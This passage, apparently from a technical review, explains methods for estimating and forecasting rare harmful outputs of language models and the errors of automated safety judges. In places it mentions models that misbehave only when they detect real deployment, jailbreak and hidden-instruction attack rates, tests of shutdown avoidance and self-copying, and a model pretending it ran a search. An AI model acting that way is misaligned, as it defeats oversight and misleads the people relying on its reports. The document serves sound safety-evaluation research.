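where αⱼ is the share of answers that come from walk j, and Zⱼ is the average of exp(λⱼ · g) over the original model's answers. Nobody knows the Z values in advance, but each can be written in terms of the samples and the other Z values, so a computer can solve for all of them together. The failure probability is then the total weight of the failures divided by the number of answers. The tester needs the score and the ability to restart the model from any point in an answer, but not the token probabilities.

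Dorman and colleagues tried the method on a story-writing model with 8 million parameters. They asked how often it writes text that is very hard to read, and how often it writes text to which it assigns an extremely high or low probability. They chose these questions because answering them, unlike evaluating safety, requires no specialist knowledge.

Yang and colleagues later tested the random walk on five events whose probability they could verify. Each event was the appearance of a particular token in a 10-token text by GPT-2 Small, and the score was that token's average log-probability. The random walk evaluated 128,000 texts for each event, which by their accounting took 1.38 times as much computing as one estimate from their own method, Iterative Unalignment.

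| True probability | Random walk | Iterative Unalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

For the two more common events, the random walk was about as accurate as Iterative Unalignment. For the three events rarer than about one in 100,000, it never produced the token. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the walk's small steps: each change keeps the start of the current text, so the walk has trouble reaching failures that look nothing like the texts around them. The standard check compares several walks to see whether they agree. Yang and colleagues warn that walks can pass this check without ever finding the event, since walks that all miss the same failures will agree with each other.

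The test put the random walk at a disadvantage, though, because Yang and colleagues used the same ten values of λ for every event, with a maximum of 1, and did not tune them. These values had little effect. For the second event in the table, the token appeared only about six times as often in the walk's texts as in ordinary ones. With larger values of λ, the walk might have found some of the rarer tokens, so one in 100,000 is the limit of this setup and not necessarily of random walks in general.

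### Rare prompts to a deterministic model

The methods so far hold the prompt fixed and let the answer vary. Research on estimating such small probabilities in language models began with the opposite case. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, drew prompts at random and used greedy decoding, so all the randomness came from the choice of prompt. They wanted the probability that the next token would be a particular target:

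p = the probability that a random prompt x makes the model choose token t.

This corresponds to the risk from rare prompts. Wu and Hilton, who worked at the Alignment Research Center, point out that a prompt almost never seen in training can become common in deployment, especially if someone is looking for it.

Two of their four methods use importance sampling, but they draw prompts instead of answers from the proposal distribution. Both rely on the target token's logit, the raw score the model gives that token before converting scores into probabilities.

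*Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* changes the probability of each token at each position in the prompt. It uses gradients to estimate how much a token would raise the target's logit, and makes helpful tokens more likely:

qᵢ(token) is proportional to pᵢ(token) · exp(sᵢ(token)/T).

Here pᵢ is the original probability of the token at position i, sᵢ is its estimated effect and T controls the strength of the change. This method treats positions separately, so it can miss a target that depends on a combination of tokens, such as one that appears only when the last two tokens of the prompt are the same.

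*Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* can find such combinations. It takes a random walk through whole prompts, changing one token at a time, and visits each prompt in proportion to its original probability times exp(the target's logit/T).

Both methods have to find prompts that trigger the target. If they find none, their estimate is zero.

### Extrapolating from activations

The other two methods run the model on ordinary prompts, record its internal state, and calculate how often a rare combination should occur, so they don't need a triggering prompt.

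*Gaussian Logit Difference* measures how far the target's logit is below the highest logit, fits a roughly normal curve to these gaps, and uses the curve to estimate the probability that the gap closes.

*Quadratic Logit Decomposition* takes the activations just before the model's final output step and divides each into two parts. One part lies along a direction chosen for its importance to the target, and the other is the remainder. The method rescales the activations so that the two parts are uncorrelated, and then assumes that they are independent. It can therefore combine every first part with every second part, so n prompts give n² artificial activations. The estimate is the share of these that would make the model choose the target.

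Suppose the target appears only when both parts are unusual, and each is unusual once in 1,000 prompts. If the parts are independent, the target appears once in a million prompts, so a sample of 10,000 will probably not contain it. But the sample will contain about 10 unusual first parts and 10 unusual second parts. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 100 million combinations, of which about 100 contain the target, and this is the correct rate of one in a million. If the target depends on only one of the parts, recombining them gains nothing. If the two parts aren't independent, the estimate will be wrong however many prompts the tester uses.

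Wu and Hilton tested all four methods on small transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and Spanish words in random order. For each kind and each model, they ran 2³² prompts, about 4.3 billion, to establish the true probabilities. They chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, so naive sampling would often have missed even the most common target.

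To compare the estimates, they used the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

A correct estimate has a loss of 0. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4 and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, so the formula treats underestimates as much worse. Since an estimate of zero has an infinite loss, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted formula that keeps them above zero. These are the average losses:

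| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent Token Gradient | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The importance-sampling methods did best. The random walk overtook the simpler method as the models grew, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models. But its loss on the largest model was still 1.48, the same as for an estimator that is always about 11 times too high or always about four times too low. The results also varied widely between kinds of prompt, with the random walk's loss on the four-layer model ranging from 0.55 to 2.30.

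Wu and Hilton nevertheless see promise in extrapolation. They imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a given hash, so importance sampling would fail. But the hash behaves like a random number, so the probability of any particular output is easy to estimate at about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. A model that misbehaves only when it recognises signs of real deployment could pose a similar problem, because testers might never find those signs.

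Their other reason is that training a model to lower an extrapolated estimate could also reduce failures that nobody has found. Training it to lower an importance-sampling estimate uses the harmful examples that the search has found, which is essentially ordinary adversarial training. But Quadratic Logit Decomposition isn't yet accurate enough for this. With many more samples it improved and then levelled off, still less accurate than the importance-sampling methods, which suggests that its assumption of independence is at fault.

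### Splitting in activation space

Most later work moved from random prompts and single tokens to random answers, which is closer to how chatbots fail in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, instead kept the original benchmark and tried to improve the extrapolation and the scoring.

Their estimator applies splitting to activations instead of text. It first fits a distribution to the activations from ordinary prompts, using Student's t-distribution because extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. The progress score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, which is negative until the model would choose the target. The method draws activations from the fitted distribution, discards those with the lowest scores, copies the others, and moves the copies by a random walk that keeps their scores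 from falling below the current threshold. It repeats this with higher thresholds until the threshold reaches zero, then multiplies the surviving fractions to get the estimate. This avoids both searching for a triggering prompt and recombining parts of different prompts.

The fitted distribution is the weak point. By default, it treats the rescaled coordinates of the activations as independent, so it can misjudge how often several are extreme at once. The random walk can also reach activations that no real text would produce. Parulekar and Liu therefore call their estimates diagnostic evidence rather than a guarantee.

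They also criticise the way Wu and Hilton adjusted estimates before scoring them. Fitting the adjustment requires the true probabilities, which a tester in a real evaluation wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu instead propose a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero:

loss = ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from the true probability p to the estimate q.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. When ε is close to zero, α = 1.5 penalizes tenfold overestimates and tenfold underestimates equally. A larger α penalizes underestimates more, and α = 2 with ε = 0 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. A separate weighting of the results makes a tenfold error count about the same at every level of rarity.

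Which method does best depends on α. With α = 1.5, activation-space splitting beat all the earlier methods tested on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. With α = 2, Quadratic Logit Decomposition beat splitting because it tends to overestimate. The earlier adjustment had partly hidden that the importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest targets.

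A loss that penalizes underestimates more than overestimates can favor a less accurate estimator. Suppose one estimator is always five times too high, while another is exactly right half the time and five times too low the other half. If the loss treats both directions equally, the second has half the loss of the first. Under the Itakura–Saito loss, where lower is also better, the first scores 0.81 and the second 1.20. An estimator that overestimates may be the right choice for someone deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough to accept. It would be a bad choice for someone ranking which of many failures to fix first, unless the overestimates are all of similar size. Anyone who publishes a comparison of estimators should therefore say which direction of error the loss penalizes more.

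The reference values for the rarest events are also uncertain, even with 4.3 billion prompts. An event with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times among them, so its reference value has a relative error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu found that this noise was much smaller than the estimators' errors, but it makes close comparisons unreliable for the rarest events.

### Choosing an estimator

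A tester who can only send prompts and read the answers has to use naive sampling. If the service also continues partial answers, a tester with a classifier that can score the text can use Weighted Ensemble sampling or the random walk. Someone with the model's weights can also use importance sampling, and can check the result with Weighted Ensemble sampling, which doesn't depend on a proposal distribution. The methods for random prompts are still research tools because nobody has tested them on natural prompts or whole answers.

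The table gives the lowest probabilities that researchers compared with a reference value in the main tests described here. The figures near one in a billion are all for single tokens. For harmful answers to a fixed request, the checks stop at around one in 10,000, so a much smaller estimate for a real safety failure is an extrapolation from easier problems.

| Method | Access required | What varies | Rarity tested | Main way of failing |
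|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive sampling | Answers only | Prompts, answers or both | Limited by budget | Finds no failures and gives only an upper limit |
| Importance sampling with a less safe variant (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights | Answers to one prompt | About 1 in 10,000 | Misses failures that the proposal rarely produces, so the estimate is too low |
| Iterative Unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Model weights and a training run for each event | Answers to one prompt | About 1 in a billion | Misses failures that its training signal leaves out |
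| Weighted Ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Continuing partial answers, a progress score and preferably activations | Answers to one prompt | About 1 in 80,000 | Poor groups make the estimates vary widely |
| Random walk (Dorman and colleagues) | Rewriting answers from any point and a progress score | Answers to one prompt | Worked at about 1 in 90,000, failed at 1 in 560,000 | Never reaches isolated failures and returns zero |
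| Importance sampling over prompts (Wu and Hilton) | Gradients and a known distribution of prompts | Prompts to a deterministic model | About 1 in a billion | Finds no triggering prompt and returns zero |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition (Wu and Hilton) | Activations and the output layer | Prompts to a deterministic model | About 1 in a billion | Wrongly assumes independence and usually overestimates |
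| Activation-space splitting (Parulekar and Liu) | Activations and the output layer | Prompts to a deterministic model | About 1 in a billion | The fitted distribution has the wrong tail, so errors vary widely between targets |

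## Forecasting failures in deployment from a small test

The estimators described so far give a failure probability for a prompt, or a kind of prompt, that the tester already has. Users of a deployed model will send millions of untested prompts, and a few may be far more likely to cause a failure than any in the test. To forecast failures in deployment, a developer must choose which quantity to predict and then make assumptions about the untested prompts.

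### Failures expected, any failure at all, and the worst prompt

Let users send N prompts, x₁ to x_N, and receive one answer to each. The expected number of failures is the sum of the per-prompt failure probabilities:

expected failures = p(x₁) + p(x₂) + … + p(x_N).

If N prompts come from a population with mean failure rate μ, the expected number of failures is Nμ. The failures don't have to be independent, because expected values add even when failures occur together.

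The chance of at least one failure is

1 − [1 − p(x₁)] × [1 − p(x₂)] × … × [1 − p(x_N)].

Multiplying the terms assumes that the model's answers are independent once the prompts are fixed. If the prompts are also independent draws from one population, the average chance is 1 − (1 − μ)ᴺ.

For the worst prompt, let F(τ) be the share of prompts in the population with a failure probability of at most τ. The chance that users send at least one prompt above τ is

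1 − F(τ)ᴺ.

This assumes that the prompts are independent draws. It doesn't involve the answers at all.

In the earlier example, Model A fails 0.1% of the time on every prompt, while Model B always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest. For 1,000 randomly drawn prompts, both models have one expected failure and a 63% chance of at least one. Their forecasts differ only for the worst prompt. Model A fails 0.1% of the time on its worst prompt, while Model B has a 63% chance of getting a prompt on which it always fails.

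Real users copy prompts from each other, which breaks the assumption of independent draws. If a million requests to Model B consist of 1,000 random prompts sent 1,000 times each, the expected number of failures is still 1,000, but there is a 37% chance of no failures. With a million independent prompts, that chance would be practically zero.

Even the expected number of failures can depend on prompts that the test lacks. A kind of prompt that makes up one in 10,000 requests and always causes a failure adds 100 failures per million requests. A test with 1,000 random prompts has about a 90% chance of containing none of these prompts.

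### A straight line through the ten worst prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the worst prompts in a test to predict how bad the worst prompts in a much larger deployment will be. They need the failure probability p of each test prompt, not just a pass or a failure. They then convert each p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score rises with p but has no upper or lower limit, so scores don't bunch up when p is near 0% or 100%. A failure probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in 10,000 has −2.22, and 50% has 0.37.

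The method uses only the ten highest scores. In a test with m prompts, roughly i/m of all prompts should score at least as high as the i-th highest, so each of the ten prompts supplies a score ψ and a share S. A straight line fitted to ln S gives

ln S = aψ + b,

where a is negative because high scores are rare. The score that one prompt in n exceeds has S = 1/n, and ln(1/n) is −ln n, so

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

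(The formula printed in the paper has ln n − b, which doesn't follow from the line before it.) Undoing the conversion gives

−ln p(n) = exp(b/a) × n^(1/a).

Every tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies −ln p by the same constant, which is less than 1.

As an example, suppose that the worst prompt in 100 has a failure probability of 0.000001 and the worst in 1,000 has 0.0001. The value of −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a drop of one third. The forecast assumes that it will keep dropping by a third:

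| Number of prompts | −ln p for the worst | Failure probability of the worst |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 0.017 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 2.7 | 0.065 |

Even when a model almost never fails on a test of 1,000 prompts, evaluators can use the results to predict that a deployment a hundred times larger will include a prompt with a failure probability of nearly 2%.

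Extreme value theory, which studies how the largest values in a sample grow with sample size, gives the reason to expect a straight line. Under its central theorem, the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, can converge to only three families of distribution. The Fréchet family covers heavy tails, where huge values keep appearing, and the Weibull family covers quantities with a fixed upper limit. The Gumbel family covers most cases in between. In the upper tail of a Gumbel distribution, the share of values above a given level falls exponentially, so the logarithm of that share is a straight line when plotted against the level.

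Jones and colleagues assume that the scores have a Gumbel tail. They argue by analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of the loss falls steadily with the logarithm of computing power. Searching through more prompts for the worst one is a bit like optimising for longer. The analogy makes the assumption plausible, but the main evidence for it has to come from tests.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a straight line will extrapolate accurately. The maximum of normally distributed scores approaches a Gumbel distribution too, but the logarithm of the normal tail probability curves downwards as scores rise, so a line that fits well locally overshoots further out. A line through the levels exceeded by one value in 100 and one in 1,000 would put the one-in-100,000 level 4.6 standard deviations above the mean, when it is really at 4.3.

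Ten points are also not many. Whatever the size of the test, the shares of the ten worst prompts run from 1/m to 10/m, so the line rests on a single factor of ten and may have to predict two or three more. In the example, if the worst of the 1,000 prompts had a failure probability of 0.00003 instead of 0.0001, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 0.003. If it had 0.0003, the forecast would be 0.06. (These figures use a line through two points. Fitting all ten dampens the effect of any one prompt.)

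### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote 100,000 prompts for each topic. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and compared each forecast with the actual worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models from which Anthropic trained them.

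Sampling enough answers to estimate such small probabilities for so many prompts would have taken a great deal of compute, so most of the experiments used a fixed target output as a stand-in for harm. As a harmless example, if a model must not reveal which city hosted the 1900 Olympics, the target could be the sentence "The 1900 Olympics took place in Paris". One pass through the model gives the probability of each word in that sentence, and multiplying these gives the exact probability of the sentence without sampling or a judge. The keyword "Paris" is more likely to be produced when the words before it are already given, but this matters only if an attacker can write the start of the model's answer.

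An answer such as "Paris hosted the 1900 Olympics" reveals just as much as the fixed sentence but isn't counted. The probability of the fixed sentence can be a tiny fraction of the probability of any revealing answer, and the two need not rise and fall together from prompt to prompt. These experiments therefore show whether the tail of the stand-in probability is predictable. The results are encouraging for forecasting real harm, but they don't measure it directly.

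The comparison method was a log-normal fit, which assumes that −ln p is log-normally distributed and estimates the curve from all the test prompts instead of the ten worst. Errors are average absolute differences in log₁₀, so 1 means a factor of ten:

| Forecast | Stand-in for harm | Line through the ten worst | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst prompt | Fixed sentence | 1.7 (a factor of about 50) | 2.4 (about 240) |
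| Share of prompts above a high threshold | Keyword | 0.8 (about 6) | 3.7 (about 4,500) |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test prompts | Fixed sentence | 1.3 (about 20) | 2.5 (about 330) |

The line was clearly better than the log-normal fit, but its average error, a factor of 50, was still large. That error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test prompts to about 22 with 1,000, while the log-normal fit hardly improved. Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across the worst-prompt tests, Jones and colleagues put that share at 72%. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 50) cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 2,500 on average.

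The line underestimated the worst prompt in 34% of cases, and the log-normal fit did so in 72%. The line forecasts the level that one prompt in n exceeds. The worst of n random prompts exceeds that level 63% of the time, so even a perfectly fitted line would underestimate that often. Jones and colleagues instead compare both figures with the 50% they expect of an unbiased method, which understates how far the fitted lines lean towards overestimating, the safer error for a release decision. They also report that the overestimates grew with the length of the forecast, as they would if the true tail bends downwards.

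A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku measured something closer to real harm. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained the keyword anywhere. Forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that deployment would bring nothing worse than the test. When the worst prompt's share of answers with the keyword was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the larger set, the method predicted that rise 75% of the time. These forecasts were much easier, though, because they extended to at most 10,000 prompts and the failures had to be common enough to show up in a few hundred answers.

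The method also worked for prompts that weren't attacks. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. For each question, they wanted to predict the highest probability of the misaligned choice under any of the system prompts. When no test prompt had raised that probability above 50%, the forecasts were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the log-normal fit. A model's choice between two options may be weak evidence of how it would act as an agent.

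A tester can use the forecasts to decide where to look next, which requires less accuracy than a release decision does. In one experiment, a tester had to choose between generating many attack prompts with a cheap model and generating fewer with an expensive one. Following the forecasts led to the better choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

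### New wordings and new topics

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer, rather than the probability of fixed sentences. Their experiment with 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests shows why one estimate per request is a poor basis for a forecast. On a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated failure probability was 5 in a trillion for the original wording and 0.15% for the worst rewording. On a request about xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimate rose from about one in a million to 19%, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 0.02% to 45%. The lowest of these estimates are unreliable, but errors in them can't explain the high ones.

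Some of the rewordings also changed the request itself. In one original, the user asked for help using a credit card dispute to "trick" a shop into a refund. In the rewording, the user admits that the customer is at fault but drops the word "trick" and asks how to proceed legally. A model that helps with the second version and refuses the first may be responding to a real difference between the requests.

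Angell and colleagues then tested whether they could use some of these prompts to predict the risk on the rest. They used a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to estimate F(τ), the share of prompts with a failure probability of at most τ, and put this estimate into the formula 1 − F(τ)ᴺ. The predictions matched the results on the other 70% well at several values of τ.

The random split makes this a weaker test than it appears. On average, seven or eight of the 25 rewordings of each request landed in the 30%. The chance that a given request had none there is 0.7²⁵, or about one in 7,500, so almost certainly all 309 topics were on both sides. The experiment therefore shows that harm estimates carry over to new wordings of familiar requests, which is useful given how much the wording matters, but it doesn't test whether they carry over to new topics. A test of that could put about 93 requests,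 with all their rewordings, on one side and predict the other 216.

Angell and colleagues also used the observed shares directly, without fitting a tail. For any threshold above the worst prompt in the 30%, F(τ) is 1, so the predicted risk is zero however many prompts users send. Forecasting a worse prompt than any in the test requires an extrapolation like that of Jones and colleagues, which Angell and colleagues suggest combining with their harm estimates.

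### What breaks a forecast

A test can be too small to sample the part of the tail that causes the worst failures. If one prompt in 5,000 contains a jailbreak that always works, a test with 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing none of them, and its ten worst prompts will then all be ordinary ones. The line from the earlier example would predict a worst failure probability of 0.017 among 100,000 prompts, but about 20 of those prompts would cause a failure every time. Nothing in the test data would look wrong, because the ordinary prompts can follow a straight line perfectly.

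When a prompt can be retried, the quantity to forecast is the chance of at least one failure across all attempts. If a prompt has a failure probability of p = 0.017 on each attempt, that chance rises to about 82% over 100 independent attempts. A forecast that counts one answer per prompt omits this increase, so developers should state how many attempts they assume. OpenAI does so for one test of GPT-6 Astra, in which attackers hid malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. The attackers' estimated success rate within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

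Adaptive attackers are a deeper problem for forecasting because they read the model's answers and adjust their next prompt. Their prompts are not independent draws from a fixed population, and a successful prompt spreads to other users. Jones and colleagues restrict their forecasts to attackers who don't adapt. To measure the risk from those who do, a developer needs an adversarial test in which the attacker can also adapt. The resulting success rate applies only to the attacker and budget tested.

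Ordinary users and their requests also change, because new features bring new kinds of request and a more capable model attracts people who would not have used the old one. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment prompts from the same source, so their accuracy figures don't include the error these changes can cause. They suggest building the test from past traffic or a small trial release.

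### Forecasts checked against real traffic

OpenAI has tried the first of those suggestions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind the company's figure of 0.07% for sexual content from GPT-5.6 Sol. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next answer. An automated judge labels the answers, and the share it labels as failures is the forecast. Because the conversations are a random sample, common requests count for more than rare ones. After the release, the same judge labels real answers from the new model to check the forecast.

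The main check concerned GPT-5.4, with forecasts for 20 kinds of failure compared with about 700,000 real conversations from March 2026. These are some of the rates per 100,000 answers:

| Kind of failure | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Misstating what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
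| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Of the 20 forecasts, 15 were within a factor of two and 19 within a factor of four. The remaining forecast, for calculator hacking, was too low by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

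Across this check and two retrospective ones, the logarithms of the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91. This overstates how good the forecasts were, because some failures are always common and others always rare. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 would have given forecasts within a factor of two for 13 of the 20 rates. The simulation did not beat this assumption overall (p = 0.66) under the scoring rule that Williams and colleagues had fixed in advance. It did better on 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on those rates, and nobody knows before a release which rates will change.

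The simulation is better at predicting the direction of change. In 13 cases, a rate of forbidden content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between releases. The simulation predicted the direction in 12 of them, and OpenAI's benchmark of difficult prompts in 7. Three of the benchmark's six misses came from a ceiling effect. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all scored 100% on its extremism prompts, so it predicted no change each time. In real traffic, the extremism rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000, fell to 0.8 and then rose to 4.6. The lowest of these rates may be based on only a few cases, but the benchmark could not have detected even a large and certain change.

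Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts in early March 2026. After GPT-5.4 was released, they improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, before looking at the outcomes. They later corrected errors in the comparison figures. The simulation's advantage over rates estimated from the difficult prompts (p = 0.047) comes from the corrected analysis, so they don't treat it as confirmed.

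Changes in users contributed less to the forecast errors than the simulation itself. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own traffic, most of the largest errors remained, which suggests that they came from differences between the simulated and real systems. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Traffic still changes over time, however, and for a typical kind of failure, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain part of this.

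Older conversations show roughly how a bigger change in users affects the forecasts. When Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that 95% of such forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. However, the errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of failure most closely tied to tools and long tasks as for the others. People rarely used chatbots for such tasks when WildChat was collected, so its prompts give the model few chances to fail in those ways.

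OpenAI now uses these simulations in its safety reviews before release. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast that about 0.056% of the model's answers would be flagged as possible harassment, before any filters outside the model were applied. For coding agents, OpenAI has another model imitate the tools, so that an unreleased agent can't damage real systems. In a simulation of internal coding work, GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns against treating this result as a measure of safety for outside customers, whose tasks differ from those of its own staff.

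Simulated traffic is still naive sampling, so it can't reliably find very rare failures. Williams and colleagues calculate that their audit of 700,000 conversations could reliably detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least once in about 35,000 answers. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, which would apply rare-event methods to realistic prompts. This would still miss a failure that depends on a feature no one used in the old conversations.

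## Errors in the judge and changes in behaviour under test

Most of the failure counts so far came from an automated judge, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of answers. When real failures are rare, most of the answers a judge flags may be harmless, and two models with very different failure rates can get almost the same score. A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, which distorts the score even if the judge makes no mistakes.

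### The floor that false alarms set

Let p be the true failure rate. The judge's sensitivity, s, is the share of real failures that it flags. Its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of safe answers that it flags. The observed rate combines the two:

q = s·p + f·(1 − p).

Suppose the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000. A million answers then give these results:

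| True failure rate | Real failures flagged | False alarms | Observed rate | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 990 | 0.999% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 0.190% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 0.109% | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.101% | 0.9% |

The last two models' true failure rates differ by a factor of ten, but their observed rates differ by only 8%. To tell them apart, a tester would need about 2.5 million answers per model with this judge, compared with about 107,000 with a perfect one.

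If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of safe answers, a model that never fails will score 99.9% on average. AILuminate's top grade allows at most 11 violations in 12,000 answers. If its judge had this false-alarm rate, a perfectly safe system would get 12 false alarms on average and miss the top grade more than half the time.

Misses distort a comparison between models less than false alarms do. If there are no false alarms, a judge that catches half of each model's failures halves both measured rates and leaves their ratio unchanged. But misses weaken a clean result. If the judge catches a share s of failures, finding no flags in n answers limits s·p instead of the failure rate p, so the rule of three gives an upper limit on p of 3/(s·n). After 10,000 answers with no flags, that limit is 0.03% for a perfect judge and 0.15% for one that catches a fifth of failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026)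 found that a judge of customer-transaction agents recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people had identified.

### Prompts with at least one flag

False alarms distort results most when a tester counts the prompts that produced at least one failure. If the judge raises one false alarm per 10,000 safe answers, a test with 10,000 answers per prompt would flag about 63% of prompts with no real failures, but the mean failure rate would rise by only 0.01 percentage points.

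Angell and colleagues counted prompts in this way, but their own results limit how much of the count false alarms can explain. Olmo-3-7B, the safest of their models, had at least one flagged answer on 17.9% of requests. If every one of those flags was false, and false alarms were equally likely on every request, the judge's false-alarm rate would be about one in 51,000. Assuming the same rate for the other models gives a pessimistic correction:

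| Model | Requests with a flag | Requests with a real failure, if all of Olmo's flags were false |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.0% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.9% | 56% |
| Phi-4 | 27.1% | 11% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 17.9% | 0% |

The main finding still holds, since Llama and Phi-4 differ widely despite similar greedy results. The figures for the two safest models are much less certain. The correction also assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on every model's answers. If it wrongly flagged one in 7,400 of Llama's answers, false alarms alone could produce Llama's 74%. Human reviewers could settle this by reading the flagged answers to each of the 232 requests involved until they found a real failure or had read them all.

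Broadwater reviewed 100 of the judge's 72,620 labels by hand but didn't report an error rate. Even if that review found no mistakes, it would only show that fewer than about 3% of the labels were wrong. The judge labelled 1.26% of GPT-OSS-20B's answers harmful, so a review of this size can't rule out that most of those labels were false alarms.

### Error rates measured on safety judges

Researchers often summarise a judge's quality by how often it agrees with people. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, the judge Qwen3Guard agreed with a majority of three people on the safety of 95 out of 100 answers to StrongREJECT prompts. But agreement is a weak measure of a judge when the model being tested scores near the ceiling. If a model fails once in 1,000 answers, a judge that never flags anything will agree with people 99.9% of the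 time.

False-alarm rates on harmless material can be very high. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 language models as judges of conversations with AI companions. Their false-alarm rates on harmless conversations ranged from 3% to 90%, with 26% for GPT-5.4, 23% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Intimate conversations are probably harder to judge than plain refusals, so these rates may not apply to a test of blunt harmful requests. In *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), automated judges flagged 352 answers to harmless prompts, about 7.8 times as many as people considered harmful, so at least 87% of the flags were false.

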